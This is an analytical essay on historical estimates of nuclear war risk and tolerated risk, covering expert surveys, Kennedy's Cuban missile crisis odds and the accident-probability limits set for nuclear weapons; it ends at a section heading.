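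Scouras also criticizes the survey for doing nothing to control the biases that affect how people answer such questions, and for treating respondents as experts on the whole question when each knew only part of it. Someone who understands how terrorists might steal uranium does not necessarily understand how a crisis over Taiwan might escalate. In his view, a better survey is possible, although experts might still disagree widely because so little is known.

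Ten years went by without a nuclear attack, which refutes only the people who answered 100 percent.

Individual estimates of nuclear terrorism from the same decade vary just as much. David Albright, who studies the spread of nuclear weapons, put the chance at less than 1 percent in ten years. William Perry, a former secretary of defense, put it at 50 percent. The physicist Richard Garwin thought it was 10 to 20 percent a year for an American or European city, and the top of that range is about 90 percent over ten years. Scouras noticed that subjective estimates tend to be either 1 percent or 50 percent, which suggests that people's intuition about this subject is rather coarse. The 1 percent figures from the 1960s and 1970 therefore call for some caution too, since people may have meant little more by them than "unlikely, but far from impossible".

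The Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, defined the event more narrowly in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024). It asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median expert answered about 5 percent and the median superforecaster about 1 percent, or roughly 0.25 and 0.05 percent a year over about 20 years. Both annual rates are well below Hellman's central figure, partly because the institute asked about the future and Hellman relied mainly on the past.

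### The Doomsday Clock

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists introduced its Doomsday Clock in 1947, with midnight standing for catastrophe, and set it at seven minutes to midnight. The clock doesn't measure the probability of nuclear war, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. Its closest Cold War setting was two minutes, in 1953, after the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests. In 1991, after a major arms reduction treaty, the Bulletin moved it back to 17 minutes. The latest setting, from January 2026, is 85 seconds, the closest so far.

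These settings cannot be converted into probabilities because the Bulletin has never defined the scale. Scouras asks, for example, whether ten minutes to midnight means half the probability of five. The clock also specifies no time period, so a given setting could refer to the next year or the next century. The Bulletin publishes short explanations of its decisions, but how it reaches them is obscure, and it may have other motives for moving the hands, such as promoting arms control or attracting attention.

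The clock also misses short crises. It stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis, and the next change, in 1963, moved it further from midnight. Scouras still thinks it captured the broad trends in international tension fairly well. Since 2007, however, the Bulletin has also considered climate change and developments in the life sciences, so the current setting of 85 seconds does not mean that the Bulletin considers nuclear war more likely today than in 1953.

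### Whether forecasters can judge such events

The best test so far of how well experts can forecast nuclear escalation is the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025). In 2024 researchers at Carnegie, an American think tank, held three one-day workshops on crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia and China. Thirty-six people took part, including nuclear specialists, country experts and forecasters with strong records. They considered imaginary crises in 2029, each of which began with 25 deaths and could then climb through five stages:

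1. Another 100 people die.
2. The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert.
3. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region.
4. The United States uses one.
5. The adversary uses one against an American state.

Participants estimated the chance of moving from each stage to the next, and could add routes that skipped stages. The researchers then combined these estimates into a probability for the whole path, much as Hellman did with his four steps. They counted any detonation outside a country's own territory as nuclear use, even a test or demonstration, which is a broader definition than usual.

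In one of the China scenarios, the highest and lowest estimates of the probability of a nuclear attack on an American state differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the same crisis happened once a second, the average wait for such an attack would be 11 seconds under the highest estimate and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe under the lowest.

Some of this difference comes from multiplying the probabilities of the five stages. Giving each stage a 10 percent chance makes the chance of reaching the final stage one in 100,000, while giving each a 1 percent chance makes it one in 10 billion. A tenfold disagreement about each stage thus becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about the outcome. Some of the difference also has no practical meaning, because people who say one in 10 billion and people who say one in a quadrillion both mean that it will not happen. But even after the Carnegie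 Endowment's researchers set aside the most extreme answers, the estimates still differed by many orders of magnitude. The researchers had hoped to learn whether a crisis with North Korea, Russia or China would be the most dangerous, but the estimates were too scattered to show which.

Forecasters with good records also disagreed. In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight of them estimated a person's chance of dying in the following month from a Russian nuclear weapon detonated over London. The highest estimate was 0.02 percent, about four million times the lowest.

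Forecasters normally earn trust by being well calibrated, meaning that events they call 10 percent likely happen about 10 percent of the time. Nobody can check this for nuclear war, because the record is far too short. Skill at forecasting elections or conventional wars may carry over to nuclear escalation, but no data shows that it does. The Carnegie Endowment's researchers found no relationship between participants' fields and their estimates, although earlier studies had found subject experts to be more pessimistic than forecasters. The estimates varied so much among the 36 participants that a real difference would have been hard to detect.

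The participants' numbers also did not match what they said. Most of them stressed how hard it was to predict the course of a crisis. Yet their estimates implied, on average, a 70 to 75 percent chance that an all-out war would come about by whichever of 16 possible routes each considered most likely. In each scenario, they picked between five and eight different routes as the most likely. Some also struggled with conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of one event given that another has already happened, even after practicing with them.

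The researchers argue that the disagreement comes from how little anyone understands about escalation, not from forecasting itself. They think forecasting can still help show why experts disagree. This is a reasonable defense, but the method does not produce a number that anyone could use as a benchmark. Their estimates are also per crisis, so converting them into yearly risks would require estimating how often such crises happen.

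Officials still make judgments of this kind and act on them. Carnegie Endowment researchers cite the journalist Bob Woodward's report that in the fall of 2022 American intelligence agencies saw a 50 percent chance of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled its troops in Kherson. The warning apparently led to a diplomatic campaign to deter Moscow. In early 2025 Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, acknowledged that fear of nuclear use was part of the reason the United States had hesitated to supply Ukraine with long-range weapons. He said that even a rise in the possibility from 5 to 15 percent was as serious as anything could be. American leaders bore some risk by continuing to support Ukraine, but they also changed what they did to lower it. They did not tolerate a 50 percent risk, because that estimate applied only to an encirclement that never happened.

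### Why there is no single tolerated risk

Suppose one American official in 1970 thought the yearly risk of nuclear war was 0.1 percent and another thought it was 5 percent. Both worked under the same policy, and neither resigned. If going along with the policy shows what risk a person tolerates, the first official tolerated 0.1 percent and the second tolerated 50 times as much, although both did the same thing. The average of their estimates is 2.55 percent, which neither of them believed.

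It also matters a lot whose beliefs we consider. If Zeckhauser is right that many weapons experts thought the danger was much lower than commonly believed, then people close to the decisions may have had lower estimates than the public figures who talked about 1 percent. Someone who supported deterrence because they believed the risk was 0.01 percent has not shown a willingness to live with 1 percent, even if 1 percent was the true figure. The group with the highest estimates in 1970 was the Office of Civil Defense, whose job was to protect people from the consequences of nuclear war, so its staff are not good examples of people who were content with the risk.

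Hellman asks whether deterrence is safe enough to rely on indefinitely, and an estimate that could be off by a factor of 10 or even 100 may be enough to answer that. A benchmark for what societies will tolerate has to be more precise. Over 42 years, a risk of 0.1 percent a year gives about a 4 percent chance of war, while 2 percent a year gives about 57 percent. A person could reasonably accept the first risk but not the second.

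## Kennedy's odds in the Cuban missile crisis

President Kennedy put the odds of war over Cuba at between one in three and even, a judgment that has had more influence than any survey. Several of the calculated estimates rely on it, and people also quote it on its own, including in writing on AI, to show how much risk a government will take.

On October 16, 1962, Kennedy learned that an American U-2 spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. He discussed this in secret for six days with a group of advisers later called the ExComm (Executive Committee of the National Security Council). On October 22 he told the public about the missiles and announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed on October 28 to remove the missiles.

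### Where the figure comes from

Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's special counsel and speechwriter, reported the president's estimate in his 1965 book *Kennedy*. As Scouras quotes it, the odds of the Soviets going "all the way to war" had seemed to Kennedy during the crisis to be "somewhere between one out of three and even". Sorensen wrote that Kennedy told him this "later" but gave no date. It must have been within about 13 months of the crisis, because Kennedy died in November 1963.

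So the figure is a secondhand report of what Kennedy remembered thinking, and it isn't clear which day it describes. The risk may have looked quite different on October 16, before Kennedy had chosen a response, than on October 27, when a missile fired from Cuba brought down a U-2 and killed its pilot. Someone who gave even odds on the worst day may have given much lower odds at the start, and estimating how dangerous such crises are requires the odds at the start.

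The quotation also refers to "war", without the word "nuclear". Scouras thinks a conventional war begun by the Soviets, perhaps in Berlin, would have been likely to turn nuclear. That seems right, but because escalation wasn't certain, the chance of nuclear war was still lower than the chance of war. If half of such wars went nuclear, Kennedy's odds would imply a 17 to 25 percent chance of nuclear war.

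Sorensen was not a neutral witness. He later admitted cutting references to the deal that helped end the crisis from Robert Kennedy's memoir when he edited it, according to a 1997 review by Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive. High odds of war also make a president who avoided it look better. None of this shows that Sorensen changed the figure, but a second witness would help confirm it.

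Later writers have mostly dropped these qualifications. Blanton himself wrote that Kennedy estimated the odds of "nuclear war" at one in three, which adds the word "nuclear" and omits the top of the range. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 50*, published in Foreign Affairs, the political scientist Graham Allison gives the odds as Kennedy's view during the standoff, without mentioning that they are a later recollection. The Harvard Gazette (2007) credits the same odds to "historians" and adds an estimate of 100 million deaths. A reader of all three might think several people had reached the same judgment independently.

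### What the other participants thought

McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, gave a far lower figure. In his 1988 book *Danger and Survival*, he put the chance of nuclear war at up to 1 in 100, but added that the risk could be "very small indeed and still much too large for comfort". In the Los Angeles Times' *A Scholarly Look at War by Ex-Aide to Presidents*, he said the danger was greater than at any time before or since, but still fairly small because Kennedy and Khrushchev both understood what a nuclear exchange would do.

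Kennedy and Bundy probably disagreed by a factor of ten or more. Kennedy was talking about war and Bundy about nuclear war, so their estimates agree only if a war between the United States and the Soviet Union had no more than a 3 percent chance of turning nuclear, which is hard to believe.

Other advisers disagreed just as widely. McNamara wrote in 1986 that he had feared he "might never live to see another Saturday night". Douglas Dillon, the Treasury secretary, recalled that "we didn't think there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange". Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, quotes both and warns that participants sometimes had reasons to exaggerate the danger or play it down. In the early 1980s, for example, McNamara and Bundy were publicly criticizing what they saw as President Reagan's brinkmanship, which gave them a motive to stress the danger of 1962. Bundy's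 low figure is therefore unlikely to be propaganda.

Paul Nitze, then an assistant secretary of defense, was even less worried than Bundy. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Paul Nitze* (1986), he recalled thinking that they were "not coming very close" to nuclear war. The United States had more conventional forces around Cuba and more nuclear forces overall, and he considered the Russians careful and rational. He did not put the risk at zero, since someone might act out of anger. The period before the ExComm had made up its mind worried him most.

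Nitze and Bundy both thought the risk was low, but for incompatible reasons. Nitze believed that American nuclear superiority had made the crisis safe, and he said that Bundy was "totally wrong" to dismiss it. In *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a joint essay in Time, several of Kennedy's advisers argued that superiority had not been critical, since nuclear war would already have been a catastrophe for both sides. They wrote that none of them had ever looked to the nuclear balance for comfort during the crisis. If they are right, Nitze's main reason for confidence was mistaken, though his argument about conventional forces near Cuba could still hold.

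General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave no odds, and his view of the risk is harder to determine. When an interviewer asked him what the crisis had taught about American decision-making, he answered that "we had little to regret", according to the OSD Historical Office's *Oral History Interview with General Maxwell D. Taylor* (1983). He could have said this because he thought the risk had been small, or because he thought it had been large and the president had handled it well.

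The peaceful outcome does little to settle the disagreement. Suppose that before the crisis, someone thought the risk of war was equally likely to be 1 in 3 or 1 in 100. Peace had a 67 percent chance if the risk was 1 in 3, and a 99 percent chance if it was 1 in 100. After the crisis ended peacefully, that person should still give the higher figure a 40 percent chance of being right.

### What Kennedy and Bundy did not know

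During the crisis, American destroyers dropped depth charges to force three Soviet submarines to the surface. No American knew that each submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. According to an account that became public in 2002, one captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to prepare to fire the torpedo at the American ships. Soviet procedures required three senior officers to agree, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded Savitsky to surface and wait for orders from Moscow. Scouras calls this perhaps the most serious incident of the Cold War.

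How close the crew came to firing is in dispute. The account depends largely on what one officer aboard, Vadim Orlov, recalled decades later, and other Soviet submariners have doubted it. Scouras writes that Savitsky "reportedly" gave the order, and Hellman writes that crew members "maintained" he did. Even if the story is accurate, Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared, not fired, and the rule requiring three officers to agree worked. Firing it at a warship would have been a use of nuclear weapons, but a full-scale war would have required several further decisions.

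Hellman thinks the submarine incident alone justifies his figure of more than 10 percent for such a crisis. Scouras, more cautiously, argues that one could defend either Kennedy's estimate or Bundy's, depending on how one interprets that incident and the other close calls, so the most dramatic discovery about the crisis has not narrowed the range of estimates.

The incident weakens Nitze's argument more, because forcing the Soviet submarines to surface created the danger. He said that the Navy had found the submarines and made them surface, "so they were not a threat".

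American officials also did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. Former participants learned about these at reunions after the Cold War. The Harvard Gazette reports that there were nine tactical missiles and that Soviet field commanders had authority to fire them. Allison puts the number of tactical nuclear weapons at 100 and writes that the local commander could have launched them without codes or orders from Moscow. Sources on the crisis do not always distinguish between the ability to launch a weapon and permission to do so.

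These weapons matter most in judging how dangerous an American attack would have been. *Nuclear Crises, 1961–1963*, a chapter in a biography of Nitze, treats it as now known that the harsher action Nitze supported would have led the Soviets to use nuclear weapons against American forces in Cuba. That is too confident, since nobody can know what a commander would have done, but an invasion would clearly have been far more dangerous than its supporters realized.

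Scouras isn't sure that Kennedy and Bundy would have given higher odds if they had known all this, because they may already have allowed for dangers of this kind without knowing the details. Other discoveries suggest lower odds. Kennedy could not have been sure how far Khrushchev would go to avoid war, but Blanton concludes from Soviet and American records that both leaders were willing to risk humiliation to avoid it. This supports Bundy's view that the two leaders were unlikely to choose war. His argument is weaker for events that neither of them controlled, such as an exhausted submarine captain's decision.

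### Turning one crisis into a yearly rate

Kennedy's odds look very much like the familiar 1 percent a year if one spreads them over the Cold War. Take the 38 years from 1953, by which time both sides had tested hydrogen bombs, to 1991. The constant yearly risk that adds up to a one-third chance of war over that period is

$$1-\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{1/38}\approx 1.06\%$$

The result depends heavily on whose odds one uses and on the length of the period:

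| Chance of war in the crisis | Yearly rate, 1953–1991 | Yearly rate, 1953–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Even (Kennedy's upper figure) | 1.8% | 0.95% |
| One in three (Kennedy's lower figure) | 1.06% | 0.55% |
| 10 percent (Hellman's minimum, for full-scale nuclear war) | 0.28% | 0.14% |
| 1 percent (Bundy's upper figure, for nuclear war) | 0.026% | 0.014% |

The crisis therefore implies a risk of 1 percent a year only if Kennedy's lower figure is averaged over about 40 years. Bundy's estimate for the same crisis gives a rate 40 times lower.

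The method is also flawed because it turns a brief peak into an average. If the one-third chance was spread evenly over the 13 days of the crisis, the risk was about 3 percent a day. The calculation treats the rest of the 38 years as if they carried no risk, which leaves out Berlin, the false alarms and Able Archer. It also leaves out the rest of 1962. The Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* explains that the two governments went on arguing for weeks after October 28 about inspections and Soviet bombers in Cuba. If each of the other 37 years had carried a risk of 0.5 percent, the average annual risk would rise from 1.06 to about 1.5 percent.

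An average risk such as 1 percent a year shows little about what people will tolerate, because nobody in October 1962 was deciding whether to accept it. Kennedy and his advisers faced a much higher risk for a short time, and they could do something about it.

### The options and the risks they carried

The participants' accounts mostly compare the options by which seemed more dangerous, without attaching probabilities to them.

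Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, recalled that a small minority of the advisers thought the missiles did not change the balance of power and required no action. Nitze remembered McNamara making a related argument, that Soviet long-range missiles and bombers could already reach the United States, so missiles in Cuba added little danger. Nitze disagreed because he thought missiles so close would arrive much sooner and would help the Soviets toward nuclear superiority. Intelligence analysts estimated that the missiles in Cuba had about half the nuclear capacity of all the intercontinental missiles in the Soviet Union.

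Kennedy thought doing nothing would also be dangerous. If the Soviets put the missiles in and the United States did not respond, he said on October 16, "then I think our risks increase", as the Arms Control Association quotes him. He expected the Soviets to move against Berlin and elsewhere, and the missiles in Cuba would be ready to fire by then. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Bundy later argued that Kennedy could not simply have accepted the missiles, partly for political reasons: his public warnings had been too clear and Congress was too determined.

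Most of the group advising Kennedy favored an air strike at first, and the Joint Chiefs unanimously called for immediate military action. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, assured the president that the Soviets would not respond. Kennedy did not believe him, saying, "If they don't take action in Cuba, they certainly will in Berlin." McNamara added that a small strike on the missile sites alone was impractical. The plan grew to 500 sorties against airfields, ports and gun positions as well as missiles, and he thought it would eventually lead to an invasion. Even with a strike that large, a general from the Tactical Air Command told Kennedy that he could not be sure of destroying every missile. Any that survived might be fired at the United States.

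McNamara supported a blockade because it applied limited pressure, which Kennedy could increase later, and left the United States in control of events. Its critics pointed out that it would not remove the missiles already in Cuba or even stop work on the sites. They also feared that the Soviets would blockade Berlin in return. McNamara later called the blockade "far less risky" than an attack, in his introduction to Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days* (1969). He wrote this after the blockade had succeeded, so hindsight may have influenced him, but it is hard to dispute that a blockade was less risky than a 500-sortie attack.

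The blockade did not rule out an attack. Nitze had drafted a plan that began with a quarantine and, if that failed, called for destroying Cuba's air defenses, then destroying the missile sites, and finally invading. Part of the blockade's risk was therefore that the United States would have to carry out the later stages.

The United States had Jupiter nuclear missiles in Turkey and Italy. By October 18, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric was writing notes about a settlement in which both sides would remove missiles, according to records at the National Security Archive. Such a trade carried the lowest immediate risk of war. Its drawbacks were mainly political, because it could look like a reward for deceiving the United States and a sacrifice of allies to protect Americans.

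### Whether Kennedy accepted the odds

Kennedy announced a blockade but also secretly offered the Soviets a trade. Robert Kennedy met with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and offered a promise not to invade Cuba and the removal of the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The United States would never acknowledge the second part. When the Soviets sent a formal letter recording the deal, Robert Kennedy handed it back, saying it could do "irreparable harm" to his political career. Dean Rusk revealed in 1987 that the president had also been prepared, as a further concession, to have the United Nations propose the same trade publicly if the crisis had gone on much longer.

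Kennedy acted as though he found a one-in-three chance of war unacceptable. He told members of Congress who wanted to invade Cuba that it would be "one hell of a gamble", and he gave up what he called "some obsolete missiles" to avoid invading. McNamara insisted on minute-by-minute reports from the Navy, over its commander's objections, so that he and the president could consider the political consequences of each move at sea.

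But Kennedy did accept a serious risk at the beginning. He met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, during the secret week and did not mention the photographs. He then implied in his speech of October 22 that trying private diplomacy first would have been inadequate. A quiet offer to trade missiles might have avoided the confrontation, though it might also have failed or given the Soviets time to finish the sites. Hellman argues that Kennedy later took actions that prolonged the crisis in a milder form. He also argues that the approaching midterm elections and other domestic concerns influenced several of the critical decisions, which would mean that Kennedy ran some of the risk for political reasons.

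I think Kennedy knowingly risked war to get the missiles out, and then worked hard to reduce that risk.

Kennedy's choice of the blockade does not show that he found a one-in-three chance of war tolerable, because every option carried some risk. Suppose he thought that the blockade carried those odds, and that doing nothing would lead to even odds of war over Berlin within a couple of years. The blockade would then have been the cautious choice. If McNamara was right that the missiles changed little, doing nothing was safer than Kennedy believed, and Kennedy unknowingly ran a larger risk than he needed to.

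The secrecy of the trade also misled people who later drew lessons from the crisis. Kennedy had bargained with the Soviets at the expense of America's allies, but Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister at the time, wrote in his introduction to *Thirteen Days* that Kennedy's hardest decision may have been his refusal to do so. Blanton argues that the story of a president who stood firm until the Soviets gave way encouraged the officials who planned the Vietnam War to trust in carefully measured threats. People who believed that story would also have overestimated how much risk Kennedy was willing to take.

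### The question Robert Kennedy meant to add

Robert Kennedy dictated his memoir in 1967 and was killed the following year, before he could finish it. In a note to the published text, Sorensen explained that Kennedy had intended to add a discussion of the basic ethical question of what circumstances, if any, give a government "the moral right to bring its people and possibly all people" under the threat of nuclear destruction.

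The ExComm had discussed ethics at length, but mostly the narrower question of whether a surprise attack on Cuba would be moral. Robert Kennedy argued that such an attack, by a very large country on a very small one, would betray American traditions and kill thousands of Cuban civilians. He recalled that the group spent more time on this question in the first five days than on any other single matter. Choosing the blockade answered his objection but not the question he wanted to add later, because a blockade could also lead to nuclear war.

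His brother's reasoning suggests one possible answer, that a government may expose its people to such a risk if every alternative is riskier. This could justify the blockade to Americans, if the president judged the alternatives correctly. It is harder to apply to "possibly all people", since a nuclear war would also have killed many people in countries that had no part in the dispute and no say in how either side handled it. Even Americans had no chance to object while the ExComm was choosing between an attack and a blockade, because Kennedy did not tell them about the missiles until he had decided.

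## The accident risks that weapon builders said they would accept

Kennedy's advisers compared the dangers of their options in 1962 without setting a maximum acceptable chance of war. The people who built and handled nuclear weapons did set such limits for premature detonation, a nuclear explosion caused by accident or malfunction before anyone has ordered it. If the government demanded far more safety from accidents than from war, that might show that it bore the risk of war only because it had to.

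### Compton's three in a million

The earliest reported limit concerned the first atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion might fuse nitrogen in the air and start a reaction that could spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1959 magazine article by the writer Pearl Buck. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if calculations had put the chance of vaporizing the earth above about three in a million. The result was slightly lower, so the project continued.

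Probably no calculation gave such a result. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, found that the reaction was extremely unlikely. A 1946 report by three other scientists explained that burning air would always lose energy to radiation faster than fusion could supply it. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent writes that he found no basis in that report for deriving a probability. He asked Bethe about the figure through a colleague, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". But according to Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe had written in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton.

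The actual risk seems to have been zero. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) describes the Livermore weapons laboratory's simulation of a 375-megaton explosion in air. Even with assumptions that strongly favored a runaway reaction, the burning stopped almost at once, after adding less than 2.5 percent to the bomb's energy.

Compton may still have been sincere about the limit. Kent thinks he probably did state it, since he never corrected Buck's article. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* calls it the only documented attempt to set an acceptable limit for this risk, and calculates that it equals about 7,000 expected deaths in the world population of 1945. Compton also told Buck that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. If she reported him correctly, he would have given up a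 weapon he thought the United States might need against Germany over a risk about 3,000 times smaller than 1 percent. But he was talking about extinction, and he described the limit after the danger had passed, when he could easily have remembered it as stricter than it was.

### Limits based on natural disasters

In 1955 the Army's Office of Special Weapons Development studied how many accidental nuclear explosions the United States could put up with. No copy of the study seems to be publicly available, but the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons* (1957) describes its method and reproduces its results. The Army's analysts took the major American catastrophes of the previous 50 years and estimated, from the deaths and property damage, how large a nuclear explosion would have done the same harm. This gave them a curve showing how often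 disasters of each size had happened. The country had survived these disasters, so they inferred that it could survive nuclear accidents at a similar rate. For peacetime, they set the limits at roughly a tenth of that rate:

| Explosive yield | Peacetime limit for all weapons of that size |
|---|---|
| Over 10 megatons | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 1–10 megatons | 1 in 20,000 a year |
| 100–1,000 kilotons | 1 in 3,300 a year |
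| 10–100 kilotons | 1 in 500 a year |
| 1–10 kilotons | 1 in 125 a year |
| 0.1–1 kiloton | 1 in 20 a year |

Later writers usually quote only two of these limits. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, for example, gives 1 in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 for atomic bombs. This makes the study look stricter than it was, because many hydrogen bombs had yields below 10 megatons. All six limits add up to about 6 percent a year, or an average of one accidental nuclear explosion every 17 years. Without the smallest weapons, the total is still about 1 percent a year. The Army's analysts were therefore prepared to accept a risk of accidental nuclear explosion about as high as the usual estimate for nuclear war, although most of these explosions would have been small.

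The 1957 report called the Army's figures "debatable", partly because they ignored how the public would react. People tend to see earthquakes and floods as tragic but unavoidable, whereas they would probably blame a nuclear accident on the "irresponsible" military and scientists. Political pressure might then hamper or curtail weapons programs. The report also warned that an accident could destroy part of the arsenal, tempt an enemy to attack, or look like an enemy attack and lead the United States to retaliate by mistake. Several of its reasons for limiting accidents were about protecting the country's nuclear forces as well as its people.

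The Army's wartime limits were about ten times higher, matching the actual rate of natural disasters. The 1957 analysts doubted that peacetime ideas of safety should apply in wartime. They considered any accident rate acceptable if it "would not significantly hamper our operational capability".

They also suggested using the wartime limits in peacetime for weapons that were ready for use, such as bombs on aircraft waiting for orders. They argued that a country that wanted to be able to retaliate had to accept some risk. They calculated a limit for each weapon by multiplying the yearly limit for its size by a ten-year life and dividing by the number of such weapons, then rounded the results into simple rules. A stored weapon of more than 1 kiloton could have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of going off by accident during its life. The limit for a ready weapon of more than 10 kilotons was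 200 times higher, at 1 in 50,000.

The limit on accident risk for ready weapons below 10 kilotons was 1 in 10,000. In the analysts' hypothetical arsenal, this left a 22 percent chance that at least one ready weapon of 1 to 10 kilotons would explode by accident within ten years. The limit they first tried was looser and would have made an accident with the smallest weapons almost certain in that time. Weaver repeats this near-certainty as the study's figure for atomic bombs on aircraft, but the analysts had rejected the limit that produced it.

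The Armed Forces Special Weapons Project published these proposals only to encourage discussion, without its commander's approval. The analysts concluded that the possibility of an accidental nuclear explosion was unacceptable "unless necessary to provide for an adequate national defense". That exception essentially applies the argument from compelled risk to accidents.

### The Walske criteria

By the mid-1960s, the military's requirements for new weapons often gave one in a million as the highest acceptable chance of premature detonation during storage and handling. They did not specify whether this limit applied to each weapon or to all weapons together, or over what period. According to Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, this worried Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the Pentagon with the Atomic Energy Commission, the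 civilian agency responsible for making the weapons. If the limit applied to each of 10,000 weapons, the chance of a premature detonation somewhere in the country's stockpile was about 1 in 100. Stevens, who worked on weapon safety for three decades, mostly at the Sandia laboratory, writes that such a risk was clearly unacceptable to anyone in authority.

In March 1968 Walske issued new limits, which people now call the Walske criteria. In normal conditions, the chance that a malfunction would set off a nuclear explosion could be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as a crash or a fire, it could be no more than one in a million per accident. Stevens multiplies the first limit by 10,000 weapons to get a national risk of 1 in 100,000, which he considers probably acceptable. The United States actually had about 30,000 weapons at the time:

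$$30{,}000\times\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}=\frac{3}{100{,}000}$$

That is about 1 in 33,000 over the lifetime of the whole arsenal, or between one and three in a million a year if weapons last 10 to 30 years.

The yearly risk under the second limit depends on how many accidents happen. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell 2011) counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, none of which caused even a partial nuclear explosion. If each had carried a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion, the combined risk would have been about 1 in 31,000.

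The criteria also covered only malfunctions in the weapon itself and not, for example, a crew member arming a bomb by mistake or someone setting one off deliberately. The 1957 analysts had guessed that human error was about ten times as likely as a component failure to cause a premature detonation. The total risk from a weapon that met Walske's limits could therefore be considerably higher than those limits. Rowan, in *A Perfect Record*, similarly warns that official risk assessments may give too little weight to human error and judgment.

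No one could check these limits against experience. By the 3/*n* rule, 32 accidents without a nuclear explosion rule out only a risk above about 9 percent per accident. Confirming a risk of one in a million would take about 3 million accidents without a nuclear explosion. The 9 percent ceiling should itself be higher, because many of the 32 accidents involved early weapons that could not have produced a nuclear explosion at the time.

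Sandia's engineers burned and crushed weapon parts, and were shocked to see circuit boards melt and form new connections, and switches meant to block electricity close. They concluded that a weapon had to fail safely in any accident, including ones that nobody had imagined. Their design surrounded the critical parts with several barriers and included components that would permanently break before the barriers did. Two barriers that each fail once in 1,000 accidents would both fail once in a million, but only if a fire or impact that breaks one is no more likely than usual to break the other.

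Walske told the Atomic Energy Commission that he did not expect the criteria to make weapons slower or more expensive to develop. The criteria are therefore weak evidence of how much the government was willing to give up for safety. He may have set strict limits partly because he thought they would require no sacrifice.

### Extending the standard to nuclear war

Martin Hellman's *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report* uses the report to examine what risk of war the Army's standard would allow. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its yield, so a bomb ten times as powerful destroys about 4.6 times the area. Hellman noticed that the limits become stricter by roughly the same factor with each tenfold increase in yield, which makes the expected damage per year about the same for every size of bomb.

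From this and the comparison with natural disasters, Hellman inferred that the Army would let accidental explosions kill as many Americans in an average year as natural disasters did. He put that number at about 500. If a full-scale nuclear war would kill 100 million Americans, the highest acceptable yearly probability is

$$\frac{500}{100{,}000{,}000}=\frac{1}{200{,}000}$$

The standard allows one full-scale war every 200,000 years, or a risk of 0.0005 percent a year. He points out in a shorter article for the Federation of American Scientists that a risk of 1 percent a year is 2,000 times higher. That risk amounts to an average of a million American deaths a year, compared with 500 from natural disasters.

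Hellman may not agree with the standard himself. In his chapter in Scouras's volume, he gives a much stricter example of an acceptable risk of deterrence failing, 1 in 100 million a year, about the chance of an asteroid causing human extinction.

Hellman acknowledges a serious problem with his reconstruction of the Army's reasoning. If the Army allowed 500 deaths a year and an explosion of over 10 megatons once in 100,000 years, it must have expected each such explosion to kill 50 million Americans, nearly a third of the population. He calls this figure ridiculously high and suspects the Army's work was sloppy.

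Part of the problem is probably his own mistake. He overlooked the 1957 report's statement that the peacetime limits were only about a tenth of the actual disaster rate. With that correction, the Army would have been allowing about 50 deaths a year, or 5 million per explosion, which is still very high but less absurd. The correction also makes the limit for full-scale war ten times stricter, at once in 2 million years. Using the Army's wartime limits instead brings it back to once in 200,000 years.

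The estimate of 500 deaths is also rough, because it uses recent weather deaths instead of those from the first half of the century. A bigger weakness is that the Army reasoned from disasters the country had already survived. The country had never lost 100 million people at once, and it might not recover from that as it recovers from floods. This suggests that the limit for war should be even stricter than Hellman's. The calculation also ignores everyone outside the United States. The exact factor of 2,000 is therefore unreliable, but correcting these errors would not bring 1 percent a year close to the Army's standard.

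The comparison leaves out what the country got in return for the risk. An accidental explosion protects nobody, but supporters of deterrence could reasonably accept more expected deaths from deterrence than from accidents if they thought abandoning it would kill more people than keeping it.

### Accidents and airborne alert

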